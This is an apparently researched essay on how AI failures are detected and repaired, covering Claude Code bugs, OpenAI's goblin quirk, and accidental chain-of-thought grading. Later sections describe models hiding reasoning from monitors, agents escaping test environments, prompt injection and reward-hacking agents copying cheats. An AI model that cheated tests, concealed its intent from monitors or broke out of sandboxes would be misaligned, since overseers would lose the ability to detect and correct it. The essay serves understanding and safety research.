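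Users learned what had gone wrong later than the engineers did. Anthropic confirmed two of the three bugs in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 9, after releasing the main fixes for both. The log didn't mention the bug that inserted foreign characters, although Anthropic had fixed it a week earlier. The company described that bug publicly in its post-mortem on September 17.

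### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code had become less capable, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) recounts. Three changes to the product caused the decline, and their overlap made it look random. The underlying models had not changed.

Anthropic made the earliest change on purpose. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, it sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen, so on March 4 Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits, which the company considered a good tradeoff. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but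 most people kept the default. On April 7, after 34 days, the company restored the higher default.

Anthropic's evaluations had detected this loss before any user did, but the company misjudged how much it mattered. It had also announced the change in an in-program message, but not everyone noticed. One user wrote that they learned of the new default only when the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they lost about a day of work.

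The change of March 26 contained a real bug. It went wrong in this way:

1. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see later why it made a particular edit.
2. To make a long conversation cheaper to continue, Anthropic stores a processed copy of it for a while. If the user goes away for long enough, the system deletes that copy and has to process the whole conversation again when the user returns.
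3. Anthropic decided that after an hour's absence, Claude Code should remove the old reasoning once, which would leave less text to process again. After that it should keep all new reasoning as usual.
4. The instruction to remove old reasoning stayed switched on. With every later message, Claude Code kept only the most recent block of reasoning and threw away the rest.
5. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of a task, this counted as a new turn, and the model lost its reasoning about that task as well.

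The model kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic thinks the bug also led to separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too fast. The conversation kept changing, so it no longer matched the stored copy, and the system had to process more of the text from scratch.

This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program, automated verification and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle for more than an hour. Anthropic calls this a corner case, but it was normal for some users, such as the programmer Simon Willison, who noted that he spends more time in such old sessions than in new ones.

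Two unrelated changes then made the bug harder to find. One was an experiment with how the servers queued messages, which ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers who installed the public version to reproduce the complaints might not see the problem. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A newer model later found the bug when given enough of the code. The company released a fix on April 10, after 15 days.

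On April 16, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was rather wordy, and added a line to Claude Code's instructions to make it briefer. The line limited the model to 25 words between uses of its tools and 100 words in most final replies. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating users' complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions one at a time to see what each did. One evaluation showed that the new line reduced performance by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

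### An explanation that fitted only part of the problem

Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March and published its post-mortem on April 23. In between, the company first implied in public statements that nothing was wrong and later presented some of the changes as improvements, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. Several users told the company they felt gaslit.

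The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD. According to LeadDev, she analysed 6,852 of her own session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and concluded that Claude had stopped reading code carefully before editing it. She posted her findings on April 2 and blamed updates Anthropic made in February, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*.

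Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that one February change had only hidden the model's reasoning from view, which would have distorted an analysis of saved files. He attributed the real change in reasoning to two deliberate decisions. In February, Anthropic had let the model decide how long to think, and in March it had lowered the default effort. He told users how to reverse both.

His reply didn't mention the bug that discarded reasoning, which was live at the time, and nothing suggests that he knew about it. The lower effort setting did explain some of the complaints, which probably made it harder to see that others had a different cause. Laurenzo had measured a decline with far more data than most users could collect, but from outside the company she couldn't tell whether a bug or a setting had caused it. February is also earlier than any of the faults that Anthropic later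 admitted.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models developed a strange but mostly harmless habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. The habit began around the time of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025.

Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the check to include them. After GPT-5.1's launch, the word "goblin" was 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies than before, and "gremlin" was 52% more common. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming and left it uncorrected.

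By March 2026, with GPT-5.4, users and staff were seeing many more mentions of goblins, and OpenAI looked again. This time it found that they came disproportionately from "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, but that could not explain why the habit was growing from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore examined the training, using Codex, its programming agent, to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures.

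This still didn't explain the goblins in ordinary replies, since training had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. OpenAI tracked both kinds of reply during training and found that goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in each, so the habit had spread beyond the personality that earned the reward. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened it. Some of the model's highly rated answers contained goblins, some of those answers were used for further training, and the next version was more likely to produce goblins.

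OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. It also removed the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its training data already contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI never offered a Nerdy version of GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did.

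When staff tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed that it talked about goblins, and OpenAI wrote an instruction to suppress this. Willison (2026) published the text, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". The instruction only hid the symptom. OpenAI's account includes a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the creatures back, which would be pointless if the model no longer mentioned them without it.

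The investigation succeeded partly because "goblin" is a rare word that a computer can count. If the same reward had taught the models to sound slightly overconfident, users would have had more reason to object, but the fault would have been harder for OpenAI to search for.

### Where the time went

The table uses the companies' own dates where they give them. "Public" marks the date the company confirmed the fault to users, if that came later.

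| Fault | Introduced | First seen | Acknowledged | Cause found | Repaired | Who noticed | Why the tests did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery (April update) | April 24–25, 2025 | Before release | April 25–27 | By April 29, in outline | April 28–29 | Testers, then users | No test for flattery; trial users liked it |
| Claude: misrouted requests | August 5, 2025 | Early August | Late August; public September 9 | By September 4 | September 4–18 | Users | Few requests affected; Claude recovered from single errors |
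| Claude: foreign characters | August 25, 2025 | Not given | By September 2; public September 17 | By September 2 | September 2 | Users, at least in part | No check for odd characters |
| Claude: likeliest words dropped | August 25–26, 2025 | Not given | By September 4; public September 9 | By September 12 | September 4–12 | Users, at least in part | Errors came and went |
| Claude Code: lower effort | March 4, 2026 | Soon after release | April 7 | Known from the start | April 7 | Users | They showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted |
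| Claude Code: lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | Not given | By April 10; public April 23 | By April 10 | April 10 | Users | Only resumed sessions affected; two other changes hid it |
| Claude Code: length limit | April 16, 2026 | By April 20 | By April 20; public April 23 | By April 20 | April 20 | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | The first set was too narrow |
| OpenAI's goblins | By November 2025 | November 2025 | November, as a quirk; March 2026, as a problem | March–April 2026 | Not in GPT-5.5 by April 29 | Users and staff | No test counted such words |

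Where the accounts date the first sighting, it was close to the release or even before it. The long delays came afterward, for different reasons. Anthropic took weeks to separate reports of misrouted requests from ordinary complaints. It knew why Claude Code was reasoning less, but took a month to change its mind. Diagnosis may have taken more than half of the 15 days that the lost-reasoning bug lasted. OpenAI counted the goblin mentions in November, then gave other work priority for about four months.

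These cases therefore give little support to the claim that nobody sees AI failures. They fit much better with a looser reading that also counts the time before the developer understands the reports. Even then, the lower effort setting and the goblins don't fit, because in both cases the company had the relevant measurements and didn't think it needed to act on them.

The number of days a bug lasts can also be a misleading measure of its harm. Anthropic misrouted some requests for 24 days before it had a serious investigation under way on August 29, and for another six days before the fix. But the misrouted share was only 0.8% in the first 24 days. If traffic was steady and the share averaged more than 3.2% over the last six days, most of the misrouted requests came in those six days. Anthropic doesn't publish the average, but this is quite possible because the share peaked at 16%. In that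 case, recognising the cause on August 29 would have prevented more harm than noticing the bug in its first week and taking just as long to diagnose it.

Repair was usually quick, but these faults were unusually easy to fix. In five of the eight cases, engineers only had to undo a recent change. The goblins and the broader flattery had become part of how the models behaved, and OpenAI addressed them with new models and months of work.

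### Complaints with no large fault behind them

The case of Codex shows why developers shouldn't simply believe their users. In the autumn of 2025, a growing number of people complained that Codex had got worse since OpenAI released a new model for it on September 15. OpenAI's own usage and its main product figures showed no decline, but it assigned some of its best engineers to investigate anyway. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the rest of the Codex team, 2025) describes what the engineers found.

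The team made all OpenAI employees use the same version as the public, removed more than 60 optional settings that might have been interfering, and re-examined over 100 code changes. It improved the feedback tool so engineers could trace a bad conversation to the hardware that ran it, and was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. After a week, it had found no single large fault.

The investigation into Codex found several small faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the team took it out of service. A bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In very long sessions, Codex replaces the conversation with a summary to save space, and its accuracy fell each time it did. More people were having such sessions. Part of the decline users felt may have come from giving Codex longer and more complicated work.

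The early complaints about Claude came from three serious bugs, while the complaints about Codex came from a collection of minor problems and changing habits, but the two sets would have looked much the same to the staff reading them. Reports with specific, reproducible examples were the most useful to both companies. Anthropic says these reports allowed it to find and fix the Claude Code faults.

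### What companies leave out

The dates above come mainly from companies' accounts of their own mistakes, and outsiders can check only some of them. The New York Times could challenge OpenAI's account of the flattery because more than 40 current and former employees talked to its reporters. Nobody has done similar reporting on Claude Code. Some users suspect that Anthropic lowered quality to save computing power, which was scarce at the time. The company denies ever doing this intentionally, and its technical explanations are detailed and plausible, but users cannot test the denial.

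A post-mortem can also be accurate but incomplete. In another reply to a dissatisfied user, bcherny reported reading five transcripts in which Claude Code had invented facts. Every request had used high effort, so the lower default wasn't the cause. The model had done no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, and he suspected the feature that lets it choose how long to think. Anthropic's post-mortem doesn't mention this feature, even as a possible cause that it had ruled out.

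The selection of cases matters more, because companies tend to publish a post-mortem when many people have complained and the explanation reflects somewhat well on them. Like the incident databases, post-mortems leave out faults that tests caught before release, which makes tests look less effective than they are, and faults that nobody caught, which makes users look better at noticing faults than they are. These four episodes therefore can't show how often users notice faults first.

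Faults that a company finds and fixes itself normally stay out of public view. For example, Anthropic's engineers found and patched the dropped-word problem in December 2024. Outsiders learned of it nine months later, because removing the patch had caused a fault that users could see.

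## Training errors that users could not see

Users can only complain about faults they can see. OpenAI's goblins came from a training mistake, but the word appeared on users' screens. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that they had mistakenly let graders read models' private reasoning during training, which changed nothing a user would recognise.

### Why developers avoid grading the reasoning

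In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each of the model's attempts at a task, and these scores provide the reward signal. Developers call each attempt an episode. The grader may be an ordinary program or another language model. Both companies want it to judge what the model did without considering the chain of thought.

Suppose a model has to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests. It writes in its reasoning, "I can't find the bug, so I'll delete the failing test," and does so. A grader that reads this sentence will give a low score. The model can get a higher score by not cheating, or by deleting the test without writing the sentence. If the grader seldom spots the cheating from the actions alone, training may well favor the second option. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then find nothing wrong, and the developer would think the cheating had stopped.

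OpenAI gives essentially this explanation for its policy against grading the reasoning, and its earlier research showed that the effect can happen. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe readable reasoning as an unusual opportunity to catch a model's intent to misbehave. They warn that this opportunity may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

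Anthropic had a similar practice. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report it publishes with a model) to make clear that it was still not training on the chain of thought.

### Months and several models

In the next system card, for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that a technical error had let the model's reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, mostly late in training. All of these episodes involved a simulated user asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

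A much larger error, which was not in the card, had affected the same model. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that reward code had access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of scientific and technical problems. The error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

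OpenAI followed in May with *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, which reports that the company had accidentally graded reasoning in some of the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected.

| Model | Share of episodes in which a grader could see the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (smaller error only) | Under 0.01% |
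| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |

The published dates allow only rough estimates of how long the errors went unnoticed. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, so at least one error went unnoticed for about half a year. At Anthropic, an early version of Opus 4.6 was running in January 2026, which suggests a delay of a few months before the April disclosure. Anthropic's larger error affected at least three models, and this count may be more useful than the number of months because each new model gave the company another chance to find the error.

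Outsiders had almost no chance of finding these errors. In April, when several of the affected models were already in use, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its training from shaping its models' reasoning. Redwood had some evidence for this, since the models often described their plans to misbehave quite openly.

OpenAI found its errors by building an automated system to detect this kind of grading and running it on past training. The company therefore found the cause first and then had to work out whether it had any effect. Usually the effect is noticed first, as with the goblins, which people saw before OpenAI looked for the cause.

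### OpenAI's search for an effect

OpenAI reported no clear reduction in how well people could monitor the affected models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It showed a draft to Redwood before publishing, and a Redwood researcher assessed the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

OpenAI compared the scores from graders that could see the reasoning with the scores from graders that couldn't, and found no easily measurable difference. It also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can identify what a model is doing. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI then repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found the score unaffected.

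Finally, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning to see how much pressure would change it. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than the training of any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

The reviewer found this moderately strong evidence. Before the tests, it was quite possible that letting a grader see the reasoning had a huge and obvious effect, and the tests ruled that out. The reviewer would have raised their estimate of the risk from the affected models on first hearing of the error, and the evidence removed 80% of that increase. The figure is one person's judgment about how much to worry, not a measurement of how much the error affected the models.

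The other 20% concerns effects too small or too narrow for the tests to detect. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote that it wanted power for itself in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and that the grader lowered the score only in those. That is 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 episodes per million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The average score would barely change, and the monitorability score might not change either, because it tests other things. Over a long training run, the model could still learn to stop writing such sentences.

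The comparison between graders could miss even a larger effect. The reviewer points out that two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ slightly, which could hide a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning. A small effect may still matter because the training run is so large. If the run covered ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1.5% of them were in affected episodes, and the reasoning changed 1% of the scores, then episodes containing 1.5 billion tokens would have had a changed score.

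That could be more pressure than researchers have applied in almost any published study of how quickly reasoning becomes misleading. OpenAI's own experiments partly answer this concern, but they covered properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and a model might learn to leave out a rare, incriminating remark faster or more slowly. OpenAI keeps the size of its training secret for commercial reasons.

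The reviewer estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the error taught the models to suppress talk of power-seeking or similarly worrying things. Even then, a model that tried to do something damaging would probably show it in its reasoning. The main risk would be that a developer misses an early sign that a model has bad goals, and that the next model learns from that model's outputs.

All of this depends partly on trusting OpenAI. Redwood Research says the company added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing, but that the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had picked its evidence to reassure people. An outsider with access to the training records could resolve more of the remaining doubt than any further public post.

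### What Anthropic could and couldn't tell

Anthropic said it did not know how much the larger error had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model gets an ordinary job and a secret, harmful side task, and has to do both without a monitor noticing. In cases with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic considered this a modest but notable sign that the model had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning.

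An earlier sign had appeared in the same test. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. The Opus 4.6 system card suggested two possible reasons: the models had learned from the written reasoning of earlier models, and they sometimes did their thinking in the visible reply, where training could shape it. The card didn't consider the larger grading error, which Anthropic disclosed only later. The error may not have caused the drop, because the two models differed in many other ways. But people can't consider an error they haven't noticed, so they may settle on the wrong explanation.

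Later results don't settle the matter. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic measured how well models follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as an order not to mention a certain word. A model that does this well could more easily hide things from a monitor. The ability peaked with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, both affected by the larger error, and declined in the next two releases. This pattern suggests that the error did damage that faded once Anthropic corrected it, but a reader commenting on Redwood's post put the share of affected episodes at 7.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, the first of those two releases. If that is right, the ability declined while the error was still almost as common as before.

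Another commenter doubted that the error could have mattered, arguing that a grader checking whether an office task is complete doesn't need the model's thoughts, so seeing them shouldn't change the score. Someone replied that graders often judge conduct too, and that even a grader meant to judge only the task would naturally mark down a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic's account supports the reply, because some of the graders it describes were preference models, which judge the quality of an answer more broadly.

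### A few hours of checking

Redwood Research was more critical of how Anthropic let this happen than of the likely damage. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts three incidents, including an earlier one with Claude Opus 4 that it attributes to unclear priorities about avoiding such training. Redwood argues that the small error in Opus 4.6 should have led Anthropic to rework its process, which might have prevented the error in Mythos Preview.

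Redwood guesses that many teams were building training tasks separately and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It suggests that somebody could have read 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance of finding at least one among 100 is:

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

Redwood thinks that someone could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours of work, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable check in about two weeks. It made these estimates in hindsight, and it calls its account of events inside Anthropic wild speculation. Someone reading the 100 examples would also have needed to know that reasoning should not have been there.

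The same check would probably have missed the smaller errors. If 0.1% of episodes are affected, as in Opus 4.8, someone reading 100 examples has only about a 10% chance of seeing an affected one. At 0.01%, the chance is 1%, and the reader would need about 30,000 examples to raise it to 95%. Redwood also proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes.

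Anthropic had other safeguards. Before training, it screened tasks for ways to cheat and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. During training, it monitored what the models did, and in a test on realistic examples of reward hacking, a key part of this monitoring reliably caught about 90%. But such a monitor has nothing to catch when a model leaves a thought out of its reasoning. In Bajaj's terms, this blindness was incidental, since a simple check would have worked.

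Redwood doesn't take the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in arguing that the models were safe. Anthropic wrote that monitoring a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intent in general. Redwood worries that the same carelessness could one day affect a more important safeguard. The problem has also recurred on a smaller scale, with the errors in Opus 4.8 that Anthropic reported after disclosing the larger one.

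### Correcting the code and correcting the model

Once found, an error like this should be easy to correct in the code, because developers only have to stop passing the reasoning to the grader. But models already trained with the error keep whatever they learned from it. Rolling back to the previous version doesn't help much, since it may have the same problem, and retraining a large model is expensive.

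The effects can also pass from one model to the next. Anthropic first teaches each new model to reason by training it on transcripts from earlier Claude models. For Opus 4.6, most of these came from Opus 4.5. Anthropic traces the chain back to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI also sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones. It could filter goblins out of its training data, but searching transcripts can't find thoughts that a model has learned not to write down.

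Some evidence suggests that further training can reverse the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about what the model then does. This stage needs no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy one. It improved monitoring in all three models tested. Their reasoning had become less readable in different ways, and one had learned to evade a monitor.

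The method also helped with models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately damaged. If it works on the largest models, a developer could apply it to every model without first proving that an error had done harm, much as Taylor and colleagues recommend for sandbagging. Checking the result would be harder than in the experiment, because nobody knows what GPT-5.4 or Mythos Preview would have written without the error. The researchers could measure the recovery in their three models because they knew what was wrong with them.

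Other changes in AI development may matter more than these accidents. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can each give models more control over their reasoning, even when developers make no mistake. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also finds that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Redwood therefore warns companies and activists not to focus too much on preventing accidental grading. A general decline in monitorability would also make it harder to isolate the effect of any one accident.

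### A missing dataset and a wrong average

Some training errors affect a model's behavior but are caught before users encounter them. While developing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic accidentally left out a dataset meant to teach the model how to respond to harmful instructions from the companies that deploy it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), early versions were too willing to follow such instructions. Testers noticed the problem before release, and Anthropic fixed it partly by restoring the dataset.

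Removing the effects of unwanted training data is harder than restoring missing data. Anthropic's Claude 4 models were trained on many published transcripts of a December 2024 safety experiment, and certain prompts made them hallucinate details from its fictional scenario. This was much rarer in Opus 4.6, and a prompt that used to trigger it no longer did. But Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity and found that it still connected the prompt with the experiment.

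An error in shared software can affect many developers' models at once. Bajaj's example of a bug that no training chart could have revealed comes from TRL, a library that many researchers use to train language models. It belongs to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The bug affected a calculation that keeps a model from drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. For each token, the software should calculate:

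ratio = (probability the new model gives the token) / (probability the earlier copy gives it)

Under one setting, TRL replaced each token's ratio with the average ratio for the whole answer. If three tokens had ratios of 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0, TRL treated all three as 1.5. It therefore treated the first token as more likely under the new model, when its probability had halved, and understated the increase for the last token.

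Bajaj describes the fault as a miscalculation in a single line, so correcting the library was presumably quick. But the correction didn't fix models that people had already trained with the faulty setting. Nobody knows how many there are, and their training records would look normal. The calculation was wrong, but Bajaj doesn't show that the resulting models behaved worse, and some may have turned out fine.

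### Agents that left their test environments

Users also can't see what agents do inside a company's training runs and tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from what was supposed to be an isolated environment. The training run had begun on May 7, according to an entry from OpenAI's timeline that Willison (2026) discusses. Warning signs could have gone unnoticed for up to about two months, though the start date alone doesn't show when the agents began to misbehave. Willison thinks a company running thousands of such tasks in parallel could easily overlook a few agents that had started leaving one another messages. He adds that he knows little about how this training works in practice.

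Claude models got into other organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30, 2026. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material for METR, an independent group that was going to investigate.

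The oldest incident went unnoticed for about seven months, although Anthropic had the complete record the whole time. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The transcripts were hard to interpret even once Anthropic had them. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. After more analysis, Anthropic concluded that Claude had been biased toward that belief and had disregarded strong evidence against it. The company also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. They would have missed the incident that most worried Anthropic, because the reasoning led the monitors to classify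 the environment as simulated too.

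## Failures that were noticed and not fixed

Some AI failures have lasted for months or years after people noticed them. These cases are the best evidence against the claim that noticing is the main obstacle. In some, nobody knew how to fix the failure completely. In others, the developer removed the symptom but not the cause, the people who saw the failure had no power to fix it, or the people who could fix it had more reports than they could handle.

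### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Prompt injection, the attack used in Gray Swan's late-2025 competition, got its name from Simon Willison in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The problem dates back at least to GPT-3, according to The Decoder, and nobody has solved it.

The model receives the user's request and any hidden instructions as one sequence of words and has no reliable way to tell which to obey. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives both together, so developers can train it to follow the user's instructions over hidden ones but can't guarantee that it will.

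In December 2025, OpenAI said that such attacks on AI browsers were probably here to stay (Nolan, 2025). That month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that they "may never be totally mitigated" (Samaa TV). Anthropic points out that every web page, document and advertisement an agent loads could carry an attack, and that an agent's ability to fill in forms and download files gives attackers a lot to exploit.

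Safeguards have made successful attacks rarer. When Anthropic tested its improved browser extension against an automated attacker that combined known techniques, about 1% of attacks succeeded. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls this a meaningful remaining risk. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct attacks but only 97.13% robust to indirect ones, which arrive in outside material. If 2.87% of indirect attacks succeed and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

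Complete products can do much worse than the best models. *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (Tech Times, 2026) reports on a review of 100 agents already in use, which found that only 11% withstood a single hostile document. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces all four attacks to the same flaw.

Noticing more attacks doesn't necessarily make agents safer. OpenAI has partly automated the search for new attacks on its agents by training a language model to act as a hacker. But *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may be mostly one attack repeated, so an agent trained on it learns little about the others.

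Companies had early warning that models mix commands with data. OpenAI launched its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025, three years after the weakness was named. This makes it hard to defend the claim by arguing that an earlier warning, before companies built products around such models, would have made the weakness easier to design around. Developers also know how to limit the damage, by keeping an agent logged out of the user's accounts or making it ask before it acts. These limits make the agent less useful, and companies have decided how much usefulness to give up.

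People seldom notice an individual attack while it is happening. A user who saw an agent forwarding private messages to a stranger could stop it, so better monitoring would reduce the harm. But monitoring would leave the weakness in place for the next attacker.

### Cheating that spread after a reviewer caught it

Catching a failure can also do little good when other AI agents can still see it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid forbade the agents to write code just to pass that test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

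When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code, where an automatic check had labelled each program accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating program labelled accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, almost always labelled as rejected, also cheated. In another experiment, copying fell only from 96% to 68% when a line stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater. One likely reason is that a rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the faulty test.

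Other measures worked better. When the record carried no labels, a warning in the team chat from an honest agent cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. But after the check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The problem also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) got a similar result in a more ordinary setting. He planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times, and Claude Code never copied the cheat but never removed it either. Other researchers cited by Vaid found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

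These results suggest that detection isn't enough, but they don't show that repair is hard. Vaid didn't test the obvious next step of deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, most of the tendency to cheat again on a new problem disappeared. Vaid also recommends running hidden tests before accepting any work, which would catch a cheat before it got a label that encourages copying. Earlier noticing could therefore help a good deal here, as long as somebody also removes the cheats that are found. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so nobody yet knows how often this happens in real teams of agents.

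### The label Google Photos stopped using

In 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, released a couple of months earlier, had labelled photos of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google quickly removed the label and acknowledged that the feature needed much more work, according to PhoneArena's *Google Photos tags dark-skinned people as gorillas, executive apologizes*.

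Reporters tested the app again eight years later for The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). They searched a collection of 44 images and got good results for cats, kangaroos and most other animals. The app found no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included all of them. The only primates it recognised were lemurs. Google had evidently blocked much more than the original label. A company spokesman said the benefit of restoring these labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

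Two former employees told the newspaper that the original cause was a shortage of photos of Black people in the training data. Google says it has since made its image collections more diverse, which may have fixed the cause, but users can't tell while the block remains. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a related product, it did not name the animal but displayed photos of other gorillas, so the underlying software could apparently recognise one.

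Keeping the block may be reasonable. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while", because few people need to find gorillas in their photos and a mistake perpetuates a racist stereotype. She also said that with billions of users, an error that affects one person in a billion will come to light. Even a good repair would be very hard to verify to that standard. By the rule of three, Google would need about three billion tests without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below one in a billion.

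This case is a strong argument for noticing failures earlier. The former employees said Google missed the problem because it hadn't asked enough of its staff to try the feature before release. Years later, internal testers found that the company's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals, and Google fixed it before any customer had the product, according to a person familiar with the incident. If testers had found the Photos error the same way, better training data would have been no cheaper, but Google would have spared Alciné the insult and had less reason to fear restoring the label.

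### Waymo's cars and school buses

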